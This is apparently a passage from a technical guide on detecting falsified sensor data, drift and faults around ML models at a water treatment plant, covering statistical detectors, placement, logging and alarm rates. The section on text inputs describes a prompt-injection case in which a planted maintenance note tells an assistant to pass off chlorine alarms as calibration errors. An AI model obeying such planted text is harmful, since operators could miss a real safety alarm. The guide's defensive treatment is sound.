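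The researchers then sent the PLC a falsely high pH reading, so the pump kept running and the water became acidic. A test on single residuals and a test on accumulated residuals both detected this. In another attack, the pump kept running after the command to stop but reported that it had stopped. Only the test on accumulated residuals raised an alarm. The forecaster predicted a small rise at each step while the real pH was falling, and the error was probably too small to distinguish from noise until it had repeated many times.

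The most common accumulating test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − d)

At each step the detector adds the size of the residual, |r(t)|, and subtracts an allowance, *d*. The sum never drops below zero. When it exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero. The allowance must be larger than the average residual size in normal running, because the sum would otherwise keep growing with no attack (*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) sets the allowance and threshold from historical residuals and applies the test to each measurement separately, so that an error in one instrument stands out.

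Suppose the residuals are in standard deviations, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 5. Normal residuals have an average size of about 0.8, so the sum tends to fall by 0.2 per sample and stays near zero. If a probe starts to read 2 standard deviations too high, the average size rises to about 2 and the sum rises by about 1 per sample, so the alarm comes after about five samples on average, or two and a half minutes at the works. For example, residuals of 1.4, 2.9, 1.7, 2.6 and 2.1 give sums of 0.4, 2.3, 3.0, 4.6 and 5.7. The fifth sum exceeds the threshold and triggers the alarm, though none of the residuals reached 3.

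With these settings and independent, Gaussian errors, the test gives roughly one false alarm per thousand normal samples. A limit on single residuals with the same false alarm rate would be about 3.3 standard deviations and would take around ten samples to catch the same bias. A plant with 40 sensors would need a lower false alarm rate, which it can get by raising the threshold and accepting slower detection.

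An allowance of 1 also means that the test ignores biases below about 0.7 standard deviations, because the average size of the residual is then smaller than the allowance and the sum never builds up. Keeping the sign of the residual helps, because random errors in opposite directions then cancel while a steady bias does not. Ma and colleagues run one sum for errors in each direction, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 8.

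Other accumulating tests use a moving average in which recent residuals count most. Like CUSUM, they respond only to errors that are too large. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) notes that an attack that shrinks the residuals lowers the moving-average score. A signal that is too smooth can be as suspicious as a noisy one, so a detector should also have a lower limit on how much each sensor varies.

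Replayed data is even harder to detect, because a recording of normal operation has the right amount of noise. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* credits Mo and Sinopoli with a countermeasure in which the plant adds a small random variation, a watermark, to its control commands. Live sensor readings reflect this variation, so its absence can reveal a recording. At the works, the watermark would appear in the dosing pump's flow meter readings within seconds, but would take hours to appear in the clarity of the treated water.

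### Learned reconstruction

PCA can only describe straight-line relationships between sensors. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, can also describe curved ones. It compresses the 40 readings into a few numbers, say eight, and then tries to rebuild all 40 from those. Engineers train it on normal data, so it learns how the sensors normally relate and tends to rebuild unusual readings badly. The size of the rebuilding error is the anomaly score.

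For the storm reading, a trained autoencoder would probably rebuild a much higher cloudiness than the one it received. But if its middle layer is too large, it can learn to copy its input and rebuild false readings as well as true ones. Mislabelled training data has a similar effect, as the contamination tests on SWaT showed.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version for the same testbed. The model treats each of the 51 sensors and actuators as a point in a network and learns how strongly each one depends on the others, both in general and in the last minute of data. It predicts a value for every point, and the anomaly score is the average of the prediction errors. A second output shows which points had the largest errors and which connections the model relied on, so that an operator knows where to start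 looking. Koistinen and colleagues cite the objection that such learned connections need not match the physical causes. The display is therefore better used as a hint than as a diagnosis, since an operator who follows a misleading connection will lose time checking the wrong pump.

The plant should keep each sensor's error as well as the average. In an average over 40 sensors, a moderate error in one sensor can be hidden by the ordinary errors of the other 39.

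### The model's own uncertainty

The earlier checks compare readings with other readings, but the last one uses the dosing model itself. The works could train five versions of the model on different random samples of the same data and compare their recommendations. They might recommend 31, 32, 32, 33 and 32 milligrams of coagulant per litre for familiar water, and 24, 31, 38, 45 and 29 for the storm reading. The averages are close, at 32 and 33.4, but the standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 8.2, so the operator should not rely on the second average.

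Agreement among models is weaker evidence than disagreement. A model made of decision trees gives the same output for every reading beyond the range of its training data, so five such models can agree closely about a flood outside that range. They can also agree because they were all trained on the same false records.

Classifiers, such as a model that sorts photographs of parts into good and scratched, usually report a probability for each class. These probabilities are a poor guide to whether an input is familiar, because they must add up to 100% even if the camera is pointing at the floor. Abdelkader and colleagues warn that unfamiliar inputs can produce wrong predictions with high confidence, and they list several methods that do better than the plain probability. One of them, the energy score, uses the raw scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. A photograph with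 raw scores of 6 and 1 gets a probability of 99.3% for the first class, and so does one with raw scores of 1 and −4, because only the difference matters. The energy score is based on the logarithm of *e*⁶ + *e*¹ for the first photograph, which is 6.0, and of *e*¹ + *e*⁻⁴ for the second, which is 1.0. Familiar inputs tend to give larger values, so the second photograph is worth checking.

### Inputs altered to mislead a model

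An adversarial input can pass a test for unfamiliar data because the attacker keeps the change small. Abdelkader and colleagues suggest hardening the model and also training a separate detector to recognise altered inputs. The detector does not change the main model's accuracy, so it avoids the extra misses that hardening caused in the pedestrian tests. However, it can only be expected to recognise the kinds of alteration it was trained on.

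Cameras that inspect products are more exposed than the dosing model. A photograph has millions of pixels with no balance rule connecting them, and changes too small for a person to notice can alter the result. One detection method runs the classifier on the original photograph and on a copy that has been slightly blurred or reduced to fewer colours. A real scratch looks much the same in both, but finely tuned pixel changes often disappear in the copy. If the classifier gives a part a 97% chance of being good in the original and 20% in the blurred copy, the 77-point gap is a reason to send the part to a human inspector. The method works better against faint, scattered changes than against a sticker on the part, which blurring leaves intact.

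A factory can also run simple checks on the camera. Abdelkader and colleagues include tests of image quality, contrast and resolution, which would catch a dirty lens or a failed lamp. Staff could also send a part with a known scratch past the camera every hour. If the system passes it as good, there is a fault somewhere between the lens and the decision.

Attackers can target all these detectors too. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* concludes from earlier studies that good results on clean data are not evidence that a detector resists deliberate changes.

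### Text as an input

Some plants also give operators a language model that answers questions from manuals, maintenance logs and alarm records. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who can write a maintenance note could add a sentence telling the assistant to describe chlorine alarms on line 2 as calibration errors, and the assistant may follow it as if the operator had written it. Range and rate limits don't apply to text, and a filter that searches for suspicious wording will miss instructions phrased in an unexpected way. Abdelkader and colleagues use NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that checks a language model's inputs and outputs against rules set by the developer. This roughly triples the usual delay and cost. Restricting what the assistant reads and does is more dependable. Kampourakis and colleagues use a language model only to explain alarms that their rules have already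 raised. It receives a summary of which rules failed and for how long, with no free text from logs, so text planted in a log cannot reach it. It also cannot change the detector's decision. Its explanations still need care, because in the published example it suggests a possible attack based on a lasting mismatch between flow, level and valve position, which a jammed valve could also cause.

### Drift across batches

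A single reading rarely reveals drift, so engineers compare a recent batch of data, perhaps a week's worth, with a reference batch from the training period. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In feature drift, the inputs change, as when a water treatment plant starts drawing from a new reservoir. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the correct output changes, as when a new supplier's coagulant is weaker and the same water needs a larger dose.

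For feature drift, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The engineers divide the reference data into bins and count what share of each batch falls into each bin:

PSI = Σ (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share ÷ reference share)

Suppose they choose four bins for river cloudiness so that each holds a quarter of the reference data.

| Bin | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
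|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest | 25% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Fairly clear | 25% | 30% | 0.01 |
| Fairly cloudy | 25% | 20% | 0.01 |
| Cloudiest | 25% | 10% | 0.14 |

The total is 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large change, so the probe's readings have shifted moderately towards clear water. The rule has no firm statistical basis, and the result depends on how many bins the engineers choose. Bayram and colleagues use a similar drift test at Uddeholm.

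The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every possible value it computes the share of each batch that lies at or below that value, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

In the example, 50% of the reference readings and 70% of the recent ones fall in the two clearest bins, so *D* is at least 0.20. If each batch held 100 independent readings, the limit for a 5% false alarm rate would be 0.19, and *D* would narrowly exceed it. With a day of 2,880 readings in each batch, the limit drops to 0.036, and the test would detect differences too small to matter.

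That second limit is also misleading because neighbouring readings are so similar that a day of them may hold only as much information as a few dozen independent readings. The plant should thin the data first, or judge the size of *D* instead of its statistical significance. It should also compare periods with similar conditions, since November will always differ from July. If it tests 40 sensors every day at the 5% level, about two will fail each day by chance.

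PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test each cover one sensor at a time, so neither would change if flow and cloudiness kept their usual ranges but stopped moving together. Running both measures on the daily T² and SPE scores would detect such a change.

Detecting concept drift reliably requires correct answers to compare with the model's predictions. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors using unlabelled data infer concept drift from changes in the inputs, so they can miss it when the inputs stay the same. The best existing method sometimes needed experts to label all of the data. At the works, engineers know the dosing model's errors within hours and can apply the same tests to them that they use on inputs, but they may wait years to learn whether a model's predictions of bearing failures were correct. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) argues that automatic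 detection has inherent limits and that monitoring should include the knowledge of people in the field. For example, someone at the works who knows that the new coagulant arrived on Tuesday can save the engineers a week of statistical analysis.

A detector's alarms can also reveal drift. Koistinen and colleagues set their threshold so that about one normal sample in a thousand exceeds it, or about one false alarm every three hours with readings every 10 seconds. If the number of alarms rises and stays high, the plant has probably moved away from the data used to set the threshold. Because the threshold applies to sudden increases in the anomaly score, it is less sensitive to slow changes and could miss a score that creeps upward for months. Plotting the score's weekly average as well could help catch such changes.

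### Drift, fault or attack

An alarm shows that a reading is abnormal, but not why. Mistaking a fault for an attack, or the reverse, can make the damage worse, according to *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025). Several kinds of evidence help to tell the causes apart.

| Evidence | Drift | Sensor fault | Equipment fault | Falsified readings |
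|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors affected | Many, in physically sensible proportions | Usually one | Several that the process connects | Whichever the attacker controls |
| Start | Often gradual, or at a known change | Sudden if stuck, slow if dirty | Either | Whenever the attacker chooses |
| Noise | Normal | Can vanish, grow or move in steps | Usually normal | Can vanish, or repeat a recording |
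| Independent measurement | Agrees with the sensor | Disagrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Records | A new water source or material | An overdue calibration | Wear found at inspection | Unexpected logins or connections |

The first three rows come from the readings themselves, and Ma and colleagues tested how well such signs distinguish equipment faults from falsified readings. After a detector raised an alarm, their program computed nine measures, including how concentrated the error was in a few sensors, whether any sensor's readings had begun to vary too little, and how widely the correlations between sensors had changed. In simulations, these measures separated the two causes with an AUC of 0.87 for the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and 0.90 for a wind farm. A standard classifier that used plain statistics for each sensor did better, at 0.95 and 0.96, but the reasons for its decisions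 are harder for an engineer to check.

The simulated attacker altered only the monitoring system's copy of the data, after the controllers had taken theirs. At the works, this resembles an attack by an intruder on the level 3 server. It does not resemble an attack that falsifies a signal a PLC also uses. In that case, the PLC would move valves in response, the disturbance would spread through the plant, and the attack would look more like an equipment fault.

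The results were much worse when Ma and colleagues added sensor faults not caused by attacks, such as calibration errors, stuck outputs and spikes. The program had to sort alarms into equipment fault, sensor fault and attack, and it averaged about 54% correct across the three classes, compared with 33% for random guessing.

A detector that uses only sensor readings cannot distinguish an attack from a sensor fault when both produce identical readings. Suppose a stuck probe reports 12.4 all afternoon, and on another day an intruder sends 12.4 all afternoon. If the detector answers "attack" with probability *p* for such readings, it is right about the attack with probability *p* and right about the broken probe with probability 1 − *p*, so its average accuracy across the two cases is always one half. Ma and colleagues prove this for any rule based on measurements alone. They confirmed it by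 testing their detectors on exact copies of attack data relabelled as sensor faults, which gave an AUC of 0.500 that a larger model or more training data would not change.

The same study also tested the program on records of real wind turbine faults mixed with artificial attacks. The program still ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.94, but the cut-off it had learned from artificial examples labelled nearly everything an attack. Resetting the cut-off from each plant's own normal data raised the average success rate on the two classes from 50% to 81%, though the program still missed about a third of the attacks.

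Attacks are also rare, which makes the label "attack" less reliable than these figures suggest. If a program correctly labels 83% of faults and 83% of attacks, and one alarm in 200 is an attack, then only about one in 42 of its "attack" labels is correct. A plant could reasonably use the label to decide which logs to read first, but should not treat it as confirmation of an attack.

The last two rows of the table are therefore the most useful. For the storm reading, a technician can take a sample of river water and measure its cloudiness by hand. If the water is clear, the readings were right and the river has changed, perhaps because a dam upstream is releasing clean water. If it is muddy, the probe or its signal is wrong. To tell which, the works needs evidence other than the readings. Ma and colleagues list maintenance records, the sensor's self-test, a second independent instrument, authenticated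 records of network messages, and security logs.

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate part of that search for systems that manage small power sources such as rooftop solar panels. Teams of analysts currently combine the physical and software evidence by hand, which is slow. The method starts with the measurement named in the incident report and finds the variable that holds it in the control software. It traces that variable back to where the data entered the program and forward to the commands it influenced. It then removes the less relevant steps and matches the remaining path and the events recorded during the incident against patterns that experts have written for different causes.

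A falsified measurement and a genuine one can have the same value but leave different traces along that path. The researchers tried the method on five cases, which included false data, ordinary faults, an attack on the program's memory, and one case designed to produce a wrong answer. These cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often it does. The method also requires the control software's source code and detailed logs, which a water works that bought its software from a vendor may not have.

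## Where the checks run and how fast they must answer

The dosing model's 30 seconds are enough time for almost any of these checks, but a fast control loop has time for very few. The choice of computer to run the checks also determines which readings reach the detector and what an intruder gains by taking over that computer.

### Four places for a detector

A plant can run a detector on the PLC, on an edge computer in a nearby cabinet, on a site server such as the one beside the historian, or in a cloud data centre. The delays below are approximate.

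| Place | Data it sees | Typical delay | Computing limits | Who maintains it | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | Its own sensors and outputs, at full speed | 1–50 ms | Little memory, and only the time that the control program leaves | Control engineers, in maintenance windows | Direct control of pumps and valves |
| Edge computer | One machine or production line | 1–100 ms | A few gigabytes of memory | Plant engineers or the equipment vendor | Power to falsify that line's readings and silence its alarms |
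| Site server | The whole site, often as averages | Seconds | Those of an ordinary server | Site IT and control staff | The same power over the whole site, and perhaps its training data |
| Cloud | Whatever the company's plants send | A fraction of a second to minutes | Very few | The cloud provider and the company's data team | Data from every plant, and perhaps a way to send them all new software |

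If an intruder falsifies the cloudiness reading between the PLC and the site server, a detector on the PLC still gets the true value, but one on the server gets the false value. If the intruder falsifies the signal before it reaches the PLC, every detector gets the false value, and the site server has the best chance of noticing because it can compare the reading with other parts of the plant. Keeping a detector in both places helps because a mismatch, such as 90 recorded at the PLC and 20 received at the server, shows that something changed the value on the way.

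Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, suggest light protections on small devices and heavier ones on the gateways above them. At the works, that could mean range and rate limits on the PLC, T² and SPE on the site server, and weekly drift tests wherever the data is stored. They also warn that edge devices are often physically accessible and that their firmware may go unpatched for long periods. An edge computer in a remote pump house therefore needs a locked cabinet and secure boot, which refuses to start software without a valid signature.

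If the plant can afford a second machine, the detector should run on a different one from the model it monitors. If they share a machine, anyone who takes it over can both change the dose and silence the alarm.

### Inline and parallel checks

An inline check examines readings before the model receives them. It can block a bad value, but it delays every answer, and each false alarm interrupts the model. A parallel check examines a copy of the readings while the model runs. The model doesn't wait for this check, so it can take longer, but it can only report a bad value, which the model may already have used.

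For the storm reading at 14:00:30, an inline T² check would stop the dosing model from computing a dose. A parallel autoencoder that took two seconds would raise its alarm after the low dose had appeared on the screen, though probably before the operator acted on it. If a model wrote setpoints to a PLC every 100 milliseconds, 20 bad setpoints would get through in those two seconds.

False alarms also matter more in a fast loop. A check that wrongly flags one reading in a thousand would block about three dosing recommendations but interrupt the 100-millisecond loop 864 times a day. Format, range and rate checks are quick and rarely wrong, so they belong inline. A new statistical detector should run in parallel at first, and the plant can move it inline once engineers know how often it is wrong.

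The model's output needs an inline check as well, such as a minimum and maximum dose. The PLC is the best place for it because nothing after the PLC can change the value before it reaches the pump.

### A time budget for a fast loop

In a hypothetical example, a model on an edge computer sets a pump's speed every 100 milliseconds to keep the pressure in a water main steady.

| Step | Typical time (ms) | Slowest expected (ms) |
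|---|---|---|
| PLC reads the sensors | 5 | 10 |
| Message travels to the edge computer | 2 | 10 |
| Format, range and rate checks | 0.1 | 1 |
| T² and SPE check | 0.2 | 2 |
| Model computes a speed | 5 | 20 |
| Limit check on the speed | 0.1 | 1 |
| Message travels back | 2 | 10 |
| PLC applies the speed in its next cycle | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 19.4 | 64 |

Engineers should plan for the slowest response times. The loop runs 864,000 times a day, so a delay that affects one run in 100,000 happens about nine times a day.

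The budget has 36 milliseconds to spare. An autoencoder check that took up to 30 would bring the total to 94 and leave a margin of only 6. If the computer has a spare processor core, it can start the autoencoder and the model together and release the speed only when both have finished. The total is then 74, because the autoencoder's 30 milliseconds replace the model's 20 instead of adding to them. A cloud check that takes 150 milliseconds or more cannot fit, so it has to run in parallel without delaying the release.

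Delay makes control worse even when the loop meets its deadline, because the controller is acting on an old reading. A loop that is otherwise stable can start to overshoot and oscillate once delayed. The trial hardware should therefore reproduce the slowest response times as well as the typical ones.

### When a check is late or stops

Each inline check needs a deadline, and the plant's operators have to decide beforehand what happens when a check misses it. Letting the unchecked reading through keeps the control loop running, but an attacker can then disable the check by overloading the computer. If the reading is blocked, the same overload takes the model out of service. Blocking is usually better if a conventional controller can take over, because the attack then only makes the plant less efficient.

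In the pump example, the PLC could hold the last speed for three missed cycles, or 300 milliseconds, and then switch to its conventional controller. The PLC has to do the timing because a frozen edge computer cannot report that it has frozen. Each message should also carry a counter, and the PLC should check that it rises. Without this check, the last speed could stay in the PLC's memory for hours and look new. Timing is less urgent at the works, where the screen can show how old the recommendation is and remove it after a minute, and the operator keeps the current dose.

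A parallel check can stop without anyone noticing, because a crashed detector raises no alarms, and neither does a working one when readings are normal. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message that another machine checks for. The heartbeat should come from the part of the program that scores readings, since a separate heartbeat program could keep running after scoring had stalled. Once an hour, the software can also send the detector a labelled test reading, such as high flow with clear water, and alert staff if no alarm follows.

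If a malformed message crashes the detector and the queue resends it after every restart, the detector keeps crashing and never reaches the next message. After a second failure, the software should set the message aside, log it and continue with the next one.

### Edge and cloud, compared in a data centre

*Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (Boadu, Kyei and colleagues, 2026) measured both placements using AWS IoT Greengrass, Amazon's software for running programs on edge computers and managing them from the cloud. The model is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and it uses readings from 14 sensors to flag an engine as within 30 operating cycles of failure. A test program generated 200 readings at five per second and either sent them all to the cloud or ran the model locally and sent only alerts and summaries.

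| | Every reading to the cloud | Model on the edge host |
|---|---|---|
| What the clock covered | Sending a reading and getting an acknowledgement | Running the model |
| Average time | 23.1 ms | 0.09 ms |
| 95th percentile | 32.8 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Data sent | 63.6 KB | 7.2 KB |
| Messages | 200 | 20 summaries, plus alerts |

Boadu and colleagues conclude that the edge decides 256 times faster than the cloud, but that ratio means little because the two times measure different things. No model ran in the cloud test, and the edge time leaves out rescaling the readings and passing messages between programs. The "edge" host was a virtual machine with two virtual processors and 2 GB of memory in Amazon's data centre, close to the cloud service. A real gateway might be slower, and a real factory's connection to the cloud would be too; they cite 150–500 milliseconds for it. The edge would still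 be faster if the local model took 100 times longer. The slowest local answer took 2.84 milliseconds, about 30 times the average, and is more useful than the ratio for setting a time budget.

The traffic saving is also uncertain. The study reports 86.8%, but a drop from 63.6 KB to 7.2 KB is 88.7%. About one reading in ten was meant to be abnormal, which would leave about 180 normal readings, or 18 summaries of ten readings each. Twenty summaries would mean that the model classified every reading as normal or that the count is wrong. The test script also sent only the averages of each ten readings, whereas the study's printed code for the deployed program puts all ten full readings in each summary, so that program would save little traffic as printed.

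Averaging also removes evidence. If one reading in ten is falsely high by 10 units, the average rises by only 1, and a cloud detector might miss the change. The plant should keep the individual readings on site for a while so engineers can examine them after an alarm.

The code has two weaknesses that earlier checks would catch. It replaces a missing sensor value with zero and runs the model anyway, the silent failure that Abdelkader and colleagues describe. The 6.1 MB model is in the restrictive ONNX format, but its input scaler is a pickle file, so anyone who can replace that file can run code on the gateway.

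On simulated engines, the model caught 91% of the readings taken close to failure, and 78% of its alerts were correct. The planned outage test, which blocks the network for five minutes, has not yet been run, so the claim that local checks continue without the cloud is based on the design. Greengrass stores messages during an outage and sends them in order afterwards. After an hour offline, a connection that can carry ten times the normal traffic would need nearly seven minutes to clear the backlog, and a cloud detector would be scoring old readings until then.

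### A model in 32 kilobytes

Scaramuzza and Tamburri's model for the cable-burying vehicle takes 32 kilobytes of memory on an ARM Cortex-M4, a processor common in small embedded devices. The Greengrass model is about 190 times larger. Their model fits because it uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Larger computers prepare the data beforehand, and the device only has to compute rolling averages and one weighted sum.

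A three-minute warning is possible because the tools at the front of the vehicle are 15 metres ahead of the guide that pushes the cable down. At 250 metres an hour, the guide reaches the same soil 3.6 minutes after the tools. The office dashboard can lag by up to 15 minutes, so a warning that depended on it could arrive long after the load peak.

The team turned operators' beliefs about load peaks into model inputs and kept those that the data supported. Pushing the guide deeper raised the risk of a peak, and an unsteady load also raised it, though less consistently. Speeding up showed no consistent effect, contrary to a widely held belief, perhaps because crews speed up only when conditions are good. The model with the supported inputs gave about half as many false alarms as one using raw readings and caught the same share of peaks.

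Most of the problems were in the data. Some records gave depth below the seabed and others gave elevation, so the team converted them to common references. The daily logs were also too coarse. One listed nearly three hours for a cable, but the sensors showed that digging began many minutes into that period, so the team used the vehicle's position to find the actual start. Errors like these can also let a fault into a detector's training data.

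The study shows that a useful model can fit on a very small processor, but does not report inference time on the device. Drift detection, automatic retraining and protection against failing hardware are future work.

The T² and SPE check would fit too. With 40 sensors and five components, it needs 200 component weights, 40 averages, 40 spreads, five variances and two limits. That is 287 numbers, or about 1.1 kilobytes. A nearest-neighbour detector that stored a year of the works' readings would need about 168 megabytes, so it belongs on a server.

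### Getting data out

Any detector outside the control network needs data from it, and every connection is a possible way in. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, warns that both state-sponsored attackers and hacktivists target exposed connections. New Zealand's NCSC, in its 2026 page on the guidance, describes the eight principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. The PLC maker Rockwell Automation summarizes one of them as outbound-only traffic, with access granted just in time for a task.

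At the works, a program beside the historian could copy new readings every 30 seconds to a staging server in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the plant and the office. The cloud detector would read from that server and never query the historian. CISA recommends such audited staging buffers for data that must cross into business networks. In CISA's example of a generator model, data collection may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. The dosing readings would use a tiny fraction of that, but vibration sensors that take thousands of samples a second could crowd out control traffic.

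A firewall that allows only outbound connections can still let commands in, because an open connection carries data both ways. The Greengrass gateway opens no port for remote logins, yet engineers can start a session on it and install software through connections that the gateway itself opened. An installation typically takes 60–90 seconds. Anyone who took over the cloud account would have the same standing route into the plant.

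A one-way gateway, or data diode, blocks that route in hardware. It has a transmitter on the plant side and a receiver on the other, with no way to send a signal back. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* recommends such hardware, which Waterfall sells, to enforce push-only transfer. It also says that the smallest sites generally lack the expertise to apply the guidance.

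The receiver behind a diode can't request a lost message again, so the sender has to number messages and send some of them twice. A cloud detector's alarm can't return through the diode either, so checks in the cloud can't run inline. The alarm has to reach the control room by phone or on a separate screen. The diode also doesn't stop false readings from passing outward.

### Letting updates in

Retrained models and detectors need a separate route into the plant. At the works, an engineer could put the signed file on the staging server and open a connection for the monthly maintenance window. A computer inside the plant would fetch the file, verify its signature and version, and pass it to the spare server for testing. The engineer would then close the connection. A plant with no network link can bring the file in on a removable drive, after scanning the drive on a computer used only for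 that purpose. CISA advises plants to approve any new remote-access path and route it through their existing DMZ or jump host (a controlled computer for remote logins).

A new alarm threshold should go through the same release process as a new detector, since a high enough threshold stops the detector from raising alarms. Companies with many sites should update one site first and wait before updating the rest, because Sen and Dasgupta warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely.

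### What to log

For every recommendation, the works should record the time, the 40 readings as the model received them, the model's version and hash, and the recommended dose. It should also record each detector's score, threshold and version, and what the operator did. The readings must come from the model's own copy because the historian's may differ. If they do, investigators know that something changed the data after the historian's copy branched off, or altered the historian later.

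CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts. If the dosing model wrote setpoints under an operator's login, nobody could later tell which changes the operator had made. A separate account also lets the plant restrict the model to reading 40 values and writing one. If the operator approves each dose, the log should name both the model and the operator.

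At eight bytes a number, the dosing model's readings take about 0.9 megabytes a day, so the works can keep them for years. A control loop with forty readings every 100 milliseconds would produce about 276 megabytes a day. A plant with many such loops might keep every reading for a month, then keep only summaries and the readings from the minutes around each alarm. It should keep the full records for longer than at least one retraining cycle, so that engineers can trace poisoned data.

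An intruder on the model's server could edit the logs stored there, so the server should send each entry immediately to another machine. That machine should accept new entries but reject changes to existing ones, and it should use different administrator accounts. Chaining the entries by hash, as Atlas does with its records, would expose a deletion or change. The machines also need synchronised clocks, or investigators may put events in the wrong order.

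The logs also need protection from unauthorised reading. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted physical attack. Years of readings, doses and alarm scores would show an intruder how the plant responds to a storm and which false readings have passed the detector.

### Tools that may not outlast the plant

Monitoring tools do different jobs. Serving software such as MLServer runs the model and answers requests. Libraries such as scikit-learn and Alibi Detect supply the statistical tests, and dashboards such as Grafana, which the cable-burying crews use, plot the results. Amazon's CloudWatch collects measurements from machines and raises alerts. Boadu and colleagues used it to track response times, traffic and anomaly counts. Commercial OT security products from companies such as Dragos mainly monitor network traffic and equipment. They may detect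 an outsider reprogramming a PLC, but probably would not detect drift in the dosing model.

A plant can easily run for 30 years, longer than most software products last, and a product's licence can change in that time. The London company Seldon released Alibi Detect, a library for finding outliers, adversarial inputs and drift, as open source under the permissive Apache licence. In January 2024, it announced that future versions would use the Business Source License, which allows free testing but requires payment for production use (Seldon, 2024). Earlier versions kept the Apache licence, and MLServer remained open source.

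Seldon's *Releases* records the licence change in version 0.11.5. Several other changes in that version keep the library compatible with newer releases of its dependencies. A plant that freezes an old free version must do that maintenance itself or freeze everything else on the machine too. Version 0.11.5 also lets the library load array files that contain pickled data, which brings the risks of that format.

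In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed Alibi Detect as active, with 141 open issues and a code change that month. SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) reported that TrueFoundry, a startup that sells software for managing AI models and agents, bought Seldon in June 2026 for an undisclosed price. In the post *TrueFoundry + Seldon* (2026), TrueFoundry's chief executive, Bajaj, describes the purchase as Seldon's "business and customers" and promises support while those customers move to TrueFoundry's platform.

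TrueFoundry (2026) says that Seldon's drift and outlier detection will feed into that platform. It is unclear from either announcement whether Alibi Detect will continue as a separate library, or under what licence. TrueFoundry expects new spending to go to language models and agents, and describes predictive models as mostly built, so a water works that wants a drift test for 40 sensors is probably not its main target customer.

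Seldon's *License* for Core v1 sets a change date for the restrictions on each version, four years after its release. If the same terms apply to Alibi Detect, a plant could use version 0.12.0, released by mid-2024, more freely from 2028. The plant would not get security fixes as a result of that change.

Plants can prepare for the loss of a tool by storing its installer and dependencies, and by asking commercial vendors for a right to the source code if support ends. They should also keep their detectors in a form that doesn't depend on one product. The T² and SPE check consists of two formulas and 287 numbers, so an engineer could reprogram it in almost any language. The engineer could then use a file of recorded readings with their correct scores to check that the new version works like the old one.

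## False alarms and detection rates on real plants

Every alarm takes up someone's time in the control room, and most alarms from a security detector are false. At the works' 2,880 decisions a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms daily, and a rate of 1% gives about 29.

Attacks are far rarer than that. If the plant is under attack for one hour a year, the attack covers 120 of the year's 1,051,200 samples. If the detector flags 90% of those, it flags 108.

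| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Normal samples flagged in a year | Attack samples flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 10,511 | 108 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,051 | 108 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 105 | 108 | 51% |

Even if the detector flagged all 120 attack samples at the 0.1% false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real would rise only from 9% to 10%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to about half.

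A detector also finds faults, which are more common than attacks. Suppose a probe also fails for one full day every month, and the detector flags 90% of those samples. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 97% of all flagged samples are then real. But the roughly 31,000 real flags come from only 12 faults, while about 1,000 false flags are scattered through the year. Most of the events an operator has to investigate are therefore false alarms, even though most flagged samples are real.

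### From flags to alarms

Operators respond to incidents, so the software should group flagged samples into events before it alerts anyone. Kampourakis and colleagues do this with two thresholds. An event begins when the score rises above the upper threshold and ends only when it falls below the lower one, set at 75–88% of the upper. With a single threshold, a score hovering around it would start a new alarm every few samples. They then merge events separated by no more than 6 to 10 steps and discard the very short ones.

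Discarding short events is a persistence rule. On real plants false flags come in runs, so the rule removes fewer of them than it would if they were independent. With independent false flags at a 0.1% rate, the chance of four in a row is one in a trillion, so requiring four in a row would remove nearly all of them. But when an operator switches to a different pump, for example, the readings may look odd for ten minutes and produce 20 flags in a row. Grouping turns those 20 flags into one alarm, but the alarm is still false.

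The persistence rule, which requires four flagged samples in a row, also delays the alarm by at least 90 seconds at the works and can hide weak signals. If the detector flags 90% of the samples in an hour-long attack, it will meet the rule almost at once. If it flags a scattered 10%, the chance of four in a row at any point in the hour is only about 1%. A rule requiring five flags within an hour would catch the attack with 10% of samples flagged about 99% of the time. It would rarely fire on independent false flags, but would still fire on the pump change.

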